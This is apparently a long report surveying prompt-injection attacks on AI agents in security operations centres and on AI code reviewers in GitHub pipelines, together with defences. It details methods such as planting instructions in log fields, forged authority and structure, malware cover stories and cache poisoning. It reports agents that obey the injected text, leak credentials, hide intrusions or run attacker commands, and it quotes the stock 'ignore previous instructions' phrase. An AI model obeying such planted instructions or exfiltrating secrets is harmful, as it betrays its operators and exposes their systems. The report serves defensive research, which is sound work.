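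Not all of this text reaches the model intact, because the software in between may shorten, convert or drop fields. *Poisoning the SOC*, which Seymour presented at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that are still present after logs enter a working SIEM, and reports tests of whether text in each field reaches and steers the agents. Conversion can weaken an attack without stopping it. In a hotel-booking application that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, the only text an outsider could get into the records was a web address, and the standard encoding for addresses garbled the instruction, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of trials.

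### One failed login, from keyboard to summary

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, by a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, traces the whole route from attacker to model through logs of web server activity, remote logins and Windows sign-ins. The Windows case starts with an attacker who can reach a machine over the network but has no password for it.

The attacker tries to sign in anyway. In the username field, they enter "Administrator" followed by an instruction to give a different workstation name and network address in any summary. In the domain field, which normally identifies the group of computers an account belongs to, they add an instruction not to mention the change.

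Windows rejects the attempt and writes event 4625, its standard record of a failed sign-in, with both fields as the attacker typed them. The consultant had expected the fields to be too short to hold instructions, because the documentation limited usernames to 20 characters. In LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Windows recorded all 120 characters that the consultant entered in each field, and the true limit may be higher.

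The SIEM collected the event and passed it to a model to summarise. The summary gave the correct time and reason for the failure, but it listed the source of the attempt as a workstation named PAYROLL, with an address the attacker had chosen, and recommended checking that address for signs of compromise. An analyst who followed this advice would have investigated the wrong machine while the intruder worked elsewhere. The original event still contained the true workstation name and address, so the deception depended on the analyst not opening it.

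LevelBlue reported the field lengths to Microsoft, which decided the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That is reasonable if the only question is whether Windows has a fault, because Windows accurately recorded what it received, and cutting off long usernames would destroy evidence. A 20-character limit would have blocked this instruction, but other log fields hold far more text. The danger appears only when another product gives the event to a model, so no single vendor is clearly responsible for fixing it.

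LevelBlue showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it works. The consultant did not name the models, gave each a short, general prompt, and published single successful responses.

### Which instructions work?

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such instructions succeeded on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and attempts to insert database commands into web requests. They added one instruction to each malicious log, in a field that an attacker could control. The model then labelled the log, summarised it or recommended a response.

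The researchers tried four kinds of instruction. A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Forged authority is a false claim that an administrator has already cleared the event. Forged structure imitates the end of the log entry and adds a fake verdict, so the verdict seems to come from the system itself. The fourth kind disguises an override as encoded text.

They also compared an undefended prompt with three defences. The first put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a keyword filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The third used the tags and limited the model's output to a fixed set of labels or prewritten sentences. The combinations of instruction, defence and task made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs. The table gives the attack success rates and omits the encoded text because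 it never worked.

| Task | Instruction | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
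| Response | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Response | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides never changed a label. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to safety training, since the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is a well-known target for it. Their simulated analyst, based on earlier research, had predicted that direct overrides would fool an undefended model 92% of the time. A SOC that tests its model only with this phrase will greatly overestimate the model's safety.

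An attacker who forges authority gives the model a reason to judge an event harmless without asking it to disobey anyone. The reason is believable because real administrators do clear events.

Across all tasks and instructions, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. This average includes encoded text and direct overrides, which an attacker would soon abandon. For forged authority and forged structure, which worked more often, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

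The logs were artificial and the model is old and small, so these percentages are a poor guide to a current product, though the comparison between tasks is more useful.

### Why summaries fare worst

An injected instruction can affect more choices when a model summarises a log than when it picks a label from a short list, because the model also chooses which facts to include and how certain to sound. In 96% of cases without a defence, forged structure made the model omit the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. The model rarely gave an explicit verdict of "benign", so software that searched the summaries for that word would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

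The scoring accounts for part of the gap, because a summary counted as a failure even if it only softened the attack, while a label counted only if it was "benign". But the attacks led to a milder label for fewer than 8% of logs. The encoded text, which works as a rough control, never succeeded in any of the summary conditions. This suggests that the model did not leave out attacks on its own.

The number of other logs in the prompt also matters. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 tests of a summariser that searches a collection of logs and gives the model only the best matches. The attacker's text, hidden in a user-agent field, was meant to make the summary refer readers to the attacker's email address. Across five small open-weight models, the attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs. When the collection held only ten logs, one of them poisoned, the rate was 60.4%.

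With 50 logs, the same text reached the model every time and never worked. With 100 logs, the search step did not retrieve the text, so the 0% success rate in that test is not evidence that the models would have ignored it. A large batch seems to make the instruction less effective, but a SOC can't rely on this because analysts narrow the evidence as they investigate. When an analyst reduces a password spray to ten suspicious events, for example, the model reads a batch of the size at which this attack worked best.

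### Agents that act on the logs

Pandey and Bhujang's model could only write text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could also run commands. The agents had to debug a cloud service, which, like SOC work, involves reading logs, finding a cause and acting on it.

LogJack consists of 42 log samples. Ten are harmless controls, and 32 contain an injected command, for example to give an account more rights or to download and run a program. Many of these present the command as an official repair and cite an invented company procedure. Shah gave the samples to eight models, five times each, using software that recorded the commands without running them.

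When the prompt invited the agent to investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in just over 50%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0%. GPT-4o resisted one obvious override in all five attempts but obeyed a disguised command in all five.

Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on the harmless controls, some of which described repairs that staff had already finished, so its result is not entirely due to the attacker. A model that runs any command it finds in a log is unsafe even if nobody is attacking. Telling the agents to report their findings instead of carrying out fixes reduced the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still obeyed in 30% of trials.

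Some models detected the injection and still issued dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it in 72% of trials, but in 19% it issued a dangerous command different from the attacker's. It issued none on the harmless controls, so the injected text probably caused them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from the attacker's command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system if Shah's software had let it run.

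Pasquini and colleagues also injected text that gave a false cause for an error and a plausible fix to match, such as reverting a program to an older version with a known security hole. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the fix in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard prompt injections never worked when delivered through the same channel in the setting that had been easiest to attack. The agents also looked up real details, such as the server's exact version, and added them to the false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to an engineer who had to approve the fix.

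A few months after its perfect score on LogJack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse against GhostJacking, an attack that the Israeli startup Tenet presented at DEF CON 34. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet sent a request to a website protected by Cloudflare's firewall, which blocked the request and logged it. The request's user-agent field contained an instruction that looked like output from a security scanner. When someone asked an agent to review the blocked request, the agent followed the instruction in the log and changed the site's DNS records, which let the attacker redirect the site's web traffic and email. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6.

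The two results are compatible. Shah wrote the LogJack samples in advance and did not adapt them to a model's responses. Tenet describes using one AI agent to develop an attack on another, and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publish alarming figures. Even so, a score of zero on a fixed set of samples is weak evidence about an attacker who can keep rewriting the attack.

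Tenet also showed how passing an instruction between agents can hide its source. It sent a false error report to Sentry, which tracks software faults. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the report and repeated the suggested fix as its own finding. A coding agent then acted on that finding and ran the attacker's program. By that stage, a rule against following instructions in outsiders' text might not have helped, because the instruction came from a trusted tool.

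### Hide, mislead, exploit

*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, which Nakajima presented at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026, sorts the results of such attacks by what the attacker gains. Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, studied forensic agents, which examine a computer after a suspected intrusion. The agent in the study used Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines and can also run commands on them.

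In the main scenario, the intruder controls one Windows machine and creates a scheduled task, an entry that tells Windows to start a program at a set time. The intruder puts the instruction in the task's settings. When the agent lists the scheduled tasks, the results include the instruction. The model receives Velociraptor's results in JSON, a text format that uses brackets to mark where each item starts and ends. The intruder adds extra closing brackets so that the model will treat the data as finished and the next sentence as an order from an administrator.

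Nakajima demonstrated three outcomes:

- **Hide:** the agent reports that it found no threat.
- **Mislead:** the agent accuses a legitimate program, such as the updater for Microsoft's Edge browser, and invents reasons.
- **Exploit:** the agent uses its own tools for the attacker. In the demonstrations it gave the intruder higher privileges, ran commands on a second machine and sent out sensitive data.

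LevelBlue's false PAYROLL address is an example of misleading, and hiding is what earlier sections called suppression. Exploiting took more care than the other two. The model was more likely to treat a direct order to run a program as a possible injection, so Nakajima made each step look like a normal part of the investigation.

The agent had administrator rights in these demonstrations. Velociraptor also has an investigator role, which can collect the evidence that most investigations need but cannot run arbitrary commands. Giving the agent this role prevented the exploit attacks but not the hide and mislead attacks. Those only require the agent to read evidence and report on it, which it must do to be useful.

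A reviewer also can't easily catch a misled agent by reading its explanation. Also at DEF CON 34, Microsoft's Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, described tests of a purpose-built triage agent that changed exactly one piece of evidence in each trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the agent's verdict while its reasoning remained coherent. Wilson recommends monitoring silent closures before noisy escalations, because an analyst at least looks at the evidence when an alert is escalated.

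### Does a strict answer format help?

Nakajima measured success rates only for the hide attack, in 800 trials. Each of four models received each of four versions of the request 50 times. The versions ranged from the strictest, with set investigation steps and a fixed JSON format for the answer, to the most casual, a request for a quick look and a one-sentence impression.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | gpt-oss 120B |
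|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 100% | 34% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 100% | 96% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 98% | 74% |

Nakajima's strict format almost eliminated the attack, but with fixed answers in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, forged authority still worked on 33% of labels and forged structure on 38% of summaries. The studies used different models, but the attacks also had different aims. Nakajima's attack tried to make the model write a particular reassuring sentence, which the JSON format had no place for, while Pandey and Bhujang's attacks tried to get a harmless verdict, which was one of the permitted answers. An attacker who knew Nakajima's format could target its true-or-false field for suspicious activity, and might do better.

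Besides requiring JSON, Nakajima's strict request told the model which warning signs to look for and required reasons for the verdict, which may have kept the model on its task. The other requests lacked these details, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of JSON. With only 50 trials, a result of 0% is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

When the model was assigning labels, using fixed answers as well as tags raised the success rate of forged authority from 15% with tags alone to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang's explanation is that the model reads the false claim before the restriction applies, and the narrow choice may then push doubtful cases towards "benign".

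A fixed format is still worthwhile because it stops a misled model from passing free text to the next system, but it doesn't make the verdict correct. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support any verdict of "harmless". Software could then reject a verdict that rests only on fields the sender filled in, such as a username.

### Text in malware aimed at AI analysts

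Models in a SOC also examine suspicious files, and attackers write all the text in their own malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a half-finished program that its author named Skynet. It contained a direct override telling any AI that read the code to report finding no malware. Check Point Research tried it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither model obeyed. Nakajima cites a more successful test by the security firm Sygnia, in which comments in a script made an AI summariser ignore a well-known password-stealing tool.

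Other attackers have tried to stop the analysis altogether. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines Mac malware that the company's researchers link to North Korea with high confidence. The file contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as an expired session, a full disk or a lack of memory, which might lead an AI tool to give up. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) discusses spyware that opens with text meant to make a model refuse to continue. Conventional scanners can still detect such a file, but if a triage system treats a refusal as "nothing found", the attacker has suppressed the finding without changing the model's judgement.

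These files show that malware authors expect AI analysts to read their work, but they don't show that the text has fooled a product in use. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler version on newer models. The researchers added a section of text to malicious Windows programs without changing how they ran. The text falsely described the program as part of a security product and its suspicious abilities as normal features. This story is plausible because real EDR software also captures screens and monitors other programs.

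Gemini 2.5 Pro originally called 35 of the programs malicious, but with the cover story it called 30 of them benign. Direct overrides in the same place changed none of its verdicts to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a program benign, but they gave a verdict milder than "malicious" for 71% and 43% of the same files, respectively.

Those two figures exaggerate the attack's effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files by Gemini's original verdicts. Before the attack, GPT-5.5 Pro had rated nine of the files as merely suspicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 had rated one that way. The cover story therefore lowered at most 16 of GPT-5.5 Pro's verdicts (46%) and 14 of Claude's (40%). Both models also became less confident in verdicts that stayed the same. In a busy SOC, a file marked "suspicious" may wait behind those marked "malicious", which would give the attacker more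 time even against these models.

The cover story worked less well on Linux malware, whose behaviour did not fit it as closely. Gemini called 40% of those files benign, and the two newer models gave a milder verdict for fewer than 8%. Choi and colleagues also tried a prompt telling the model to check such claims against the file's structure. This halved the share of malicious Windows programs that Gemini called benign, but the share was still 43%.

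### Filtering what the model reads

Shah ran the 32 LogJack attacks through some commercial detectors, which scan text for prompt injections before a model sees it. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one and Google's Model Armor detected none, although both recognised the same instructions once Shah removed the surrounding log text. Timestamps and service names apparently make an injected command look like ordinary operations work. Shah reported the failure to Google, which replied that its reward programme for security flaws does not cover ways around its safety guardrails.

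Keyword filters have a similar weakness. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, adding a filter to the tags cut the success rate of attacks that forged structure in summaries from 75% to 27%. It did not reduce the success rate of attacks that forged authority in labelling, which went from 15% to 22%, a difference small enough to be chance.

AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, removes all outside text from the logs instead of trying to detect malicious text. Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends a marker word through every input it can find and records which log fields the word reaches. Once the agent is running, it replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still count and match events. None of the earlier attacks worked against protected agents. The defence can still fail if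 the setup misses a field or if a log has no regular structure it can recognise.

Replacing user-typed text with placeholders works well for an agent that repairs servers, because it rarely needs that text, but a SOC agent often does. The only sign of an attack on a database may be the command in a web address, and a placeholder would remove that evidence along with any injected instruction. A phishing email would have hardly anything left to read. A password spray is easier to recognize with placeholders, because the pattern of failures matters more than the usernames the attacker tried.

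*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes a compromise for cloud logs. Software would separate the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that the client supplies. It would shorten the client's text, neutralise special characters and mark the text as data. It would not use the raw text to link events, so an attacker could not hide a connection between two events by writing a sentence. The model would still read the attacker's words, though. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, forged structure still worked in three out of four summaries despite tags and a warning.

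## What has gone wrong when models review code in build pipelines?

Anyone with a GitHub account can post pull requests and bug reports on a public software project, so a model that reads them, like one that reads logs, may be reading text written by an attacker. The attacker can put instructions in a title, a comment or the code itself. A build pipeline also holds credentials that can be used to change a product and ship it to customers, and the best-documented attacks since late 2025 have targeted those credentials.

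### What a review job holds and who can start it

A GitHub project describes its pipeline in workflow files, which list the jobs and the events that start them. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Besides the code, a runner may hold cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing packages, according to Microsoft (2026).

GitHub also gives every job a repository token, which lets the job act on the project until the job ends. Owners have good reason to restrict this token in the workflow file, because GitHub warns that any action (a ready-made component that a workflow calls) can use the token even if the workflow never passes it on. A job that calls a model also needs an API key, and anyone who steals that key can use the model at the owner's expense.

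Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project. How much they can reach depends on the event that starts the job.

| Event | Who can start the job | What the job gets by default |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Any account, unless the owner requires approval | A read-only repository token and no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Any account | A token that can read and write, the project's secrets and its main cache |
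| New issue or comment | Any account, on a public project | The token permissions and secrets that the owner has set, and the main cache |

The second event is for jobs that need secrets to process an outsider's change, such as a test that downloads components from a private store. It starts a job without anyone's approval (The Hacker News, 2026). If the job runs the outsider's code, that code gets the job's full privileges. GitHub (2026) blames this pattern for several attacks on software suppliers. In June 2026 it changed its standard tool for fetching code to refuse code from forks in these jobs unless the owner opts out. The change doesn't cover jobs that start when someone comments, or a pull request's title, which a model can read without fetching any code.

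Using a model as a reviewer gives repository owners a reason to choose riskier trigger events. Under `pull_request`, a job started by a change from a fork gets no secrets, so the reviewer has no API key and cannot run. An owner who wants a model to check strangers' code therefore has to let strangers start a job that holds at least one secret.

The write-access check in Anthropic's Claude Code Action guards against this, and OpenAI's Codex action has a similar one. Owners can switch off either check with one line.

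### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three AI tools that run in GitHub's pipelines. Guan worked on two of them with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. "Comment and control" plays on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. In these attacks, the attacker needs no such server because the instructions arrive through GitHub and the stolen credentials leave the same way.

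The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an open-source reviewer that Anthropic publishes separately from its managed product. It copied the title of each pull request into the model's prompt, put no limit on the model's tools, and passed on all the job's environment variables, the named values in which a runner stores credentials. Guan opened a pull request and used its title to instruct the model to list the running processes with their environment variables. The model ran the command and included the output in its review, which the software posted as a security finding in a comment containing the Anthropic API key and the repository token. Both credentials also appeared in the job's log, where an attacker could collect them with less chance of anyone noticing.

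Google's Gemini CLI Action reads the title, body and comments of an issue. An injected title followed by increasingly forceful comments made it post its own API key on the issue for anyone to see.

GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code in response to issues, had more protection. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the commands that the agent ran, scanned its commits for credentials and limited its network access. Guan hid the instruction in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but the model reads. A maintainer would see an innocent request and assign the issue to Copilot. The agent then listed the variables of every process on the machine, including the parent process and the one serving its tools, whose variables GitHub had not filtered. It encoded the list and committed it to a pull request. The file contained four credentials, which the scanner did not recognise because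 they were encoded. The network restrictions allowed the push because pushing code to GitHub is part of the agent's job.

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500. Logan Kelly, citing The Register, reports that none of the three issued a public advisory or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many organisations use that catalogue to learn what to update, so those running older versions may never have heard of the problem.

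Anthropic responded by blocking the command that lists processes, but Guan points out that reading certain system files reveals the same variables. Anthropic also added a warning to the tool's documentation. *Claude Code Security Reviewer* describes the tool as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and suitable only for trusted pull requests, and advises owners to require approval before any job runs for an outsider. The advice is sound, but it means a person has to vet an outsider's change before the tool can review it.

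Guan demonstrated these attacks on test projects. The attack on Anthropic's reviewer also needs a project that gives secrets to jobs started by outsiders. Such projects exist, but Guan does not estimate how many.

### Clinejection, from an issue title to a release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a job in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from that job to Cline's official releases:

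1. The attacker opens an issue. Cline had switched off the check for write access, so any GitHub account could start the job.
2. The issue's title reaches the model as part of its prompt. The title claims that the model must install a helper package before it continues. The job gave the model a tool for running shell commands, so it could do this. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time.
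3. The package includes a script that runs during installation, and the model has no chance to inspect it. The script gets everything the job has, which was permission to read the code and write to issues, plus an Anthropic API key. None of these can publish a release.
4. The script can also write to the project's cache, a store of downloaded components that saves jobs from fetching them again. Cline's nightly release job used the same cache. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes old entries as soon as the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The script therefore fills the cache with junk and saves altered components under the names that the release job will look for.
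5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the release job loads the altered components, which run the attacker's code. This job holds the tokens for publishing to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and to two stores for code-editor extensions.
6. The attacker uses those tokens to publish the real product. Cline used them for nightly test versions, but the extension stores tie a token to a publisher instead of a single extension, and on npm both versions belonged to the same package.

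Cline had applied least privilege to the triage job's repository token. Willison (2026) notes that the job also had no access to the release secrets, which should have limited the damage. A reviewer who checked only the job's credentials would probably have approved it. The weakness was the shared cache, which GitHub makes available to every job in a project, even one that has no use for it.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after several attempts to reach Cline. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials. However, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a line that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI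 agent. The release was available for about eight hours and, according to Rescana, was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw is not malware, but the same method could have been used to install malware.

The first part of the route is less certain than the last. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautioned that nobody had publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Khan had noticed failed nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February with the distinctive traces of Khan's own published cache-poisoning tool. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test on GitHub before the disclosure and then used the triage job. That is the most plausible account, and under it, a sentence that a stranger wrote in an issue title led to software being changed on thousands of machines.

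GitHub has since blocked the fourth step for every project. Jobs that outsiders can start may still read the main cache but can no longer write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Cline also stopped keeping an npm token. Its pipeline now proves its identity to npm each time it publishes, according to the advisory in OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source packages.

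### The same fault in Google's and Anthropic's own projects

Google's Gemini CLI repository had a flaw similar to Cline's, so Cline's developers were not unusually careless. Daelman described the Gemini CLI flaw in *PromptPwnd* in December 2025, two months before the Cline disclosure. A model sorted new issues in a job that held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could change code.

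Google had restricted the model to four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited or commented on an issue. Even so, an issue with a fake section of project instructions could make the model write its credentials into the issue's public text, where an attacker could read them. Daelman's colleagues at the security company Aikido tested this on a private copy with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido also reports finding the pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies, though it sells a scanner that looks for it.

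In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found a way past the write-access check in Anthropic's action. The check let through any GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues on public projects where nobody has installed it. Only one of the action's two modes had a second check that the user was human.

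RyotaK used this on the kind of workflow that Anthropic ran in its own repositories. The issue's text imitated an error message, and the model tried to recover by following the instructions in it. The workflow's list of permitted tools covered only issues and labels, but Claude Code also allowed simple file-reading commands without approval. The model read the job's environment variables and wrote them into the issue. The variables included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the project's code and workflows. Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that depended on it.

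Anthropic fixed the check four days after RyotaK's report in January 2026, and eventually paid $4,800 for this and related findings. RyotaK also found that Anthropic's published example for sorting issues switched off the write-access check, as Cline had done. Anthropic's documentation called that setting risky but gave issue labelling as an acceptable use, provided the job could write only to issues. RyotaK showed that even this is too much access, because an attacker who steals a token that can write only to issues can edit an issue after a trusted user has written it and before a more privileged job reads it. The second job then treats the attacker's words as the trusted user's. Anthropic's action now ignores text edited after the job starts.

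Anthropic later began removing credentials from the environment of commands that Claude Code launched, but Microsoft then found that the file-reading tool ran inside the main process, where the credentials remained. Its researchers told the model to copy out the API key as part of a "compliance review" and to drop the first seven characters. These instructions got around both the model's refusals and GitHub's scanner. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked access to the files involved.

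*PT-2026-48540* (Positive Technologies, 2026) lists another flaw, CVE-2026-47751, in which an outsider put a configuration file in a pull request. When a trusted user asked Claude to look at the change, the file ran the outsider's code on the runner. The write-access check did not stop this because a trusted user had started the job.

Prompt injection is only one way into a pipeline. InfoQ (2026) reports that in late February 2026, an automated GitHub account that described itself as an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 attacked seven repositories and ran its code in five. The successful attacks that Orca Security describes exploited older faults, such as `pull_request_target` jobs that ran a stranger's code. The account also tried prompt injection on a Claude-based workflow, but failed. A project that removed its AI reviewer would still have to do most of the work of securing its pipeline.

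### When the review itself is wrong

An attacker may be able to get a flaw into a product without stealing a credential if the reviewing model misses the flaw or labels it safe and a maintainer then merges the change as usual. This attack is harder to notice than credential theft because a review that missed a flaw looks the same as a review of clean code.

In the clearest demonstration, a reviewer missed malicious code and ran it. For AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, researchers added a malicious program and a script that launched it to geopy, a Python library for finding places on a map. In the README, they described the script as a security checker. They added harmless source code whose name matched the program's, so that the program seemed to come from it. Then they asked coding agents to test the library's security.

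Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex inspected the files, judged the program safe and ran it. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in modes where a classifier decides which commands need a person's approval. The researchers designed it for Claude Code, but it also worked on Codex without changes. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither model found one. The README only recommended a tool, as many README files do, and made no obvious attempt to override the models' instructions.

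The researchers ran this proof of concept on their own machines, so it shows that such a review can fail but not how often. The failure rate probably depends heavily on the model, as it did when Choi and colleagues added cover stories to malware. Their samples were compiled programs, whereas source code has comments, names and documentation, which give a reviewer more to check but an attacker more places to support a false story.

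Some maintainers of real packages already write text for AI models to read. The AI Now Institute cites jqwik, a Java testing tool whose maintainer added text in 2026 telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The maintainer was protesting against AI coding and did not disguise the instruction, so the case is weak evidence of how a careful attacker would fare.

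A reviewer can also miss a flaw that nobody has tried to hide. To reduce false alarms, Claude Code Security Review discards several kinds of findings, including denial of service (overloading a program until it stops working) and open redirects, which let a link to a trusted website send visitors to a different one. The list is public, so an attacker could choose a kind of flaw that the tool ignores. Owners can also give the reviewer a file describing what else to ignore. Anthropic's suggested setup loads the version of the project that the pull request proposes, so if the file is kept in the project, a pull request might be able to change the rules used to review it.

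An attacker may even get a model to write the malicious code. Microsoft found a case on a fork of a large documentation project, where a bot read new issues and could open pull requests in response. Someone filed an issue that asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and gave precise editing steps. The bot added an invisible image tag that would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker if anyone had merged the change and published the page. Microsoft suspects the attacker was using the fork for practice. On a live project, the pull request would have come from the project's own bot, which a busy maintainer might trust more than a stranger.

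### Which of these would narrower permissions have prevented?

| Case | Narrower access that would have stopped it | What the attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, Claude reviewer | No commands, and no reading of files outside the project | Influence the review |
| Comment and Control, Gemini; PromptPwnd | No credentials within the model's reach | Get issues sorted wrongly |
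| Comment and Control, Copilot | No credentials in any process on the agent's machine | Get bad code proposed |
| Clinejection | No shell commands, or a separate cache for releases | Get issues sorted wrongly |
| Claude Code Action flaw | No reading of environment variables | Start the job and edit issues |
| AI Now's geopy test | No running of the code under review | Have the library pass as safe |

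Narrower permissions would have prevented every credential theft in the table, usually with little effect on the model's task. For example, a model does not need a shell to label an issue. Khan recommended limiting Cline's triage job to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, and not using caches in any job that can publish.

Restricting the obvious permissions did not stop these attacks. Cline used a narrow repository token, Google allowed only four commands, and GitHub filtered Copilot's environment variables. In each case the attacker used access that the restriction didn't cover, such as a shared cache, a public text field or a neighbouring process. An owner has to identify everything a job can read, write or leave behind for another job, which is much harder than reading the permissions in a workflow file.

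The Claude Code Action flaw also shows that a rule about who may start a job can fail. Anthropic had such a rule, but a mistake in the code that enforced it let anyone start one. RyotaK has reported about 50 other ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. An owner should therefore expect some of these checks to fail, and the damage then depends on what the job can access.

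Microsoft advises against AI workflows that combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A model that reviews strangers' code has to read untrusted input and post its findings, so following this advice means removing its access to secrets. That includes its own API key, which a separate program would have to hold.

Even then, the reviewing model's comments could lead a maintainer to believe that a malicious change is safe. Permissions can't prevent this, because the attack needs only the model's ability to read the change and comment on it. Whoever approves the merge has to catch the problem, and developers told Anthropic that many of those people only skim.

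## How can an agent's permissions be cut down to its task?

A SOC agent is harder to limit than a model that only labels GitHub issues, because it needs a tool for searching logs. The same tool can find one suspicious sign-in or copy a year of sign-ins for the whole company, so the owner has to limit how the agent uses it.

### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an owner can apply least privilege. The examples here are for an agent that investigates the password-spray alert.

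| Level | What the owner limits | Example in a SIEM |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has | It can search logs but has no tool for editing alert rules |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | It can look up an employee's account only after finding a successful sign-in |
| Arguments | The values in a tool call | Its searches must name the address in the alert and cover at most 24 hours |
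| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | It receives the time and outcome of each sign-in but no phone numbers |
| Delegation | What it can pass on to another agent | A helper that checks who owns an address cannot search the logs |

Ordinary credentials rarely restrict an action's arguments, meaning the details of what is done. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program some access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, which are permissions such as reading contacts or making transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope for transfers does not specify the recipient or the amount, so the bank cannot tell the transfer the user requested from any other. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, finds a similar problem in common software for building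 agents, which by default treats giving a model a tool as authorising what the model does with it.

### Checking each call outside the model

A policy engine is ordinary software that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a set of rules. The model can submit calls but cannot edit the rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a policy engine whose rules cover both the tool and its arguments. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

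1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. They allow one search, for an email from Alice with a particular subject line. The engine blocks every call that no rule allows.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule-writing model proposes three more tools, for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message.
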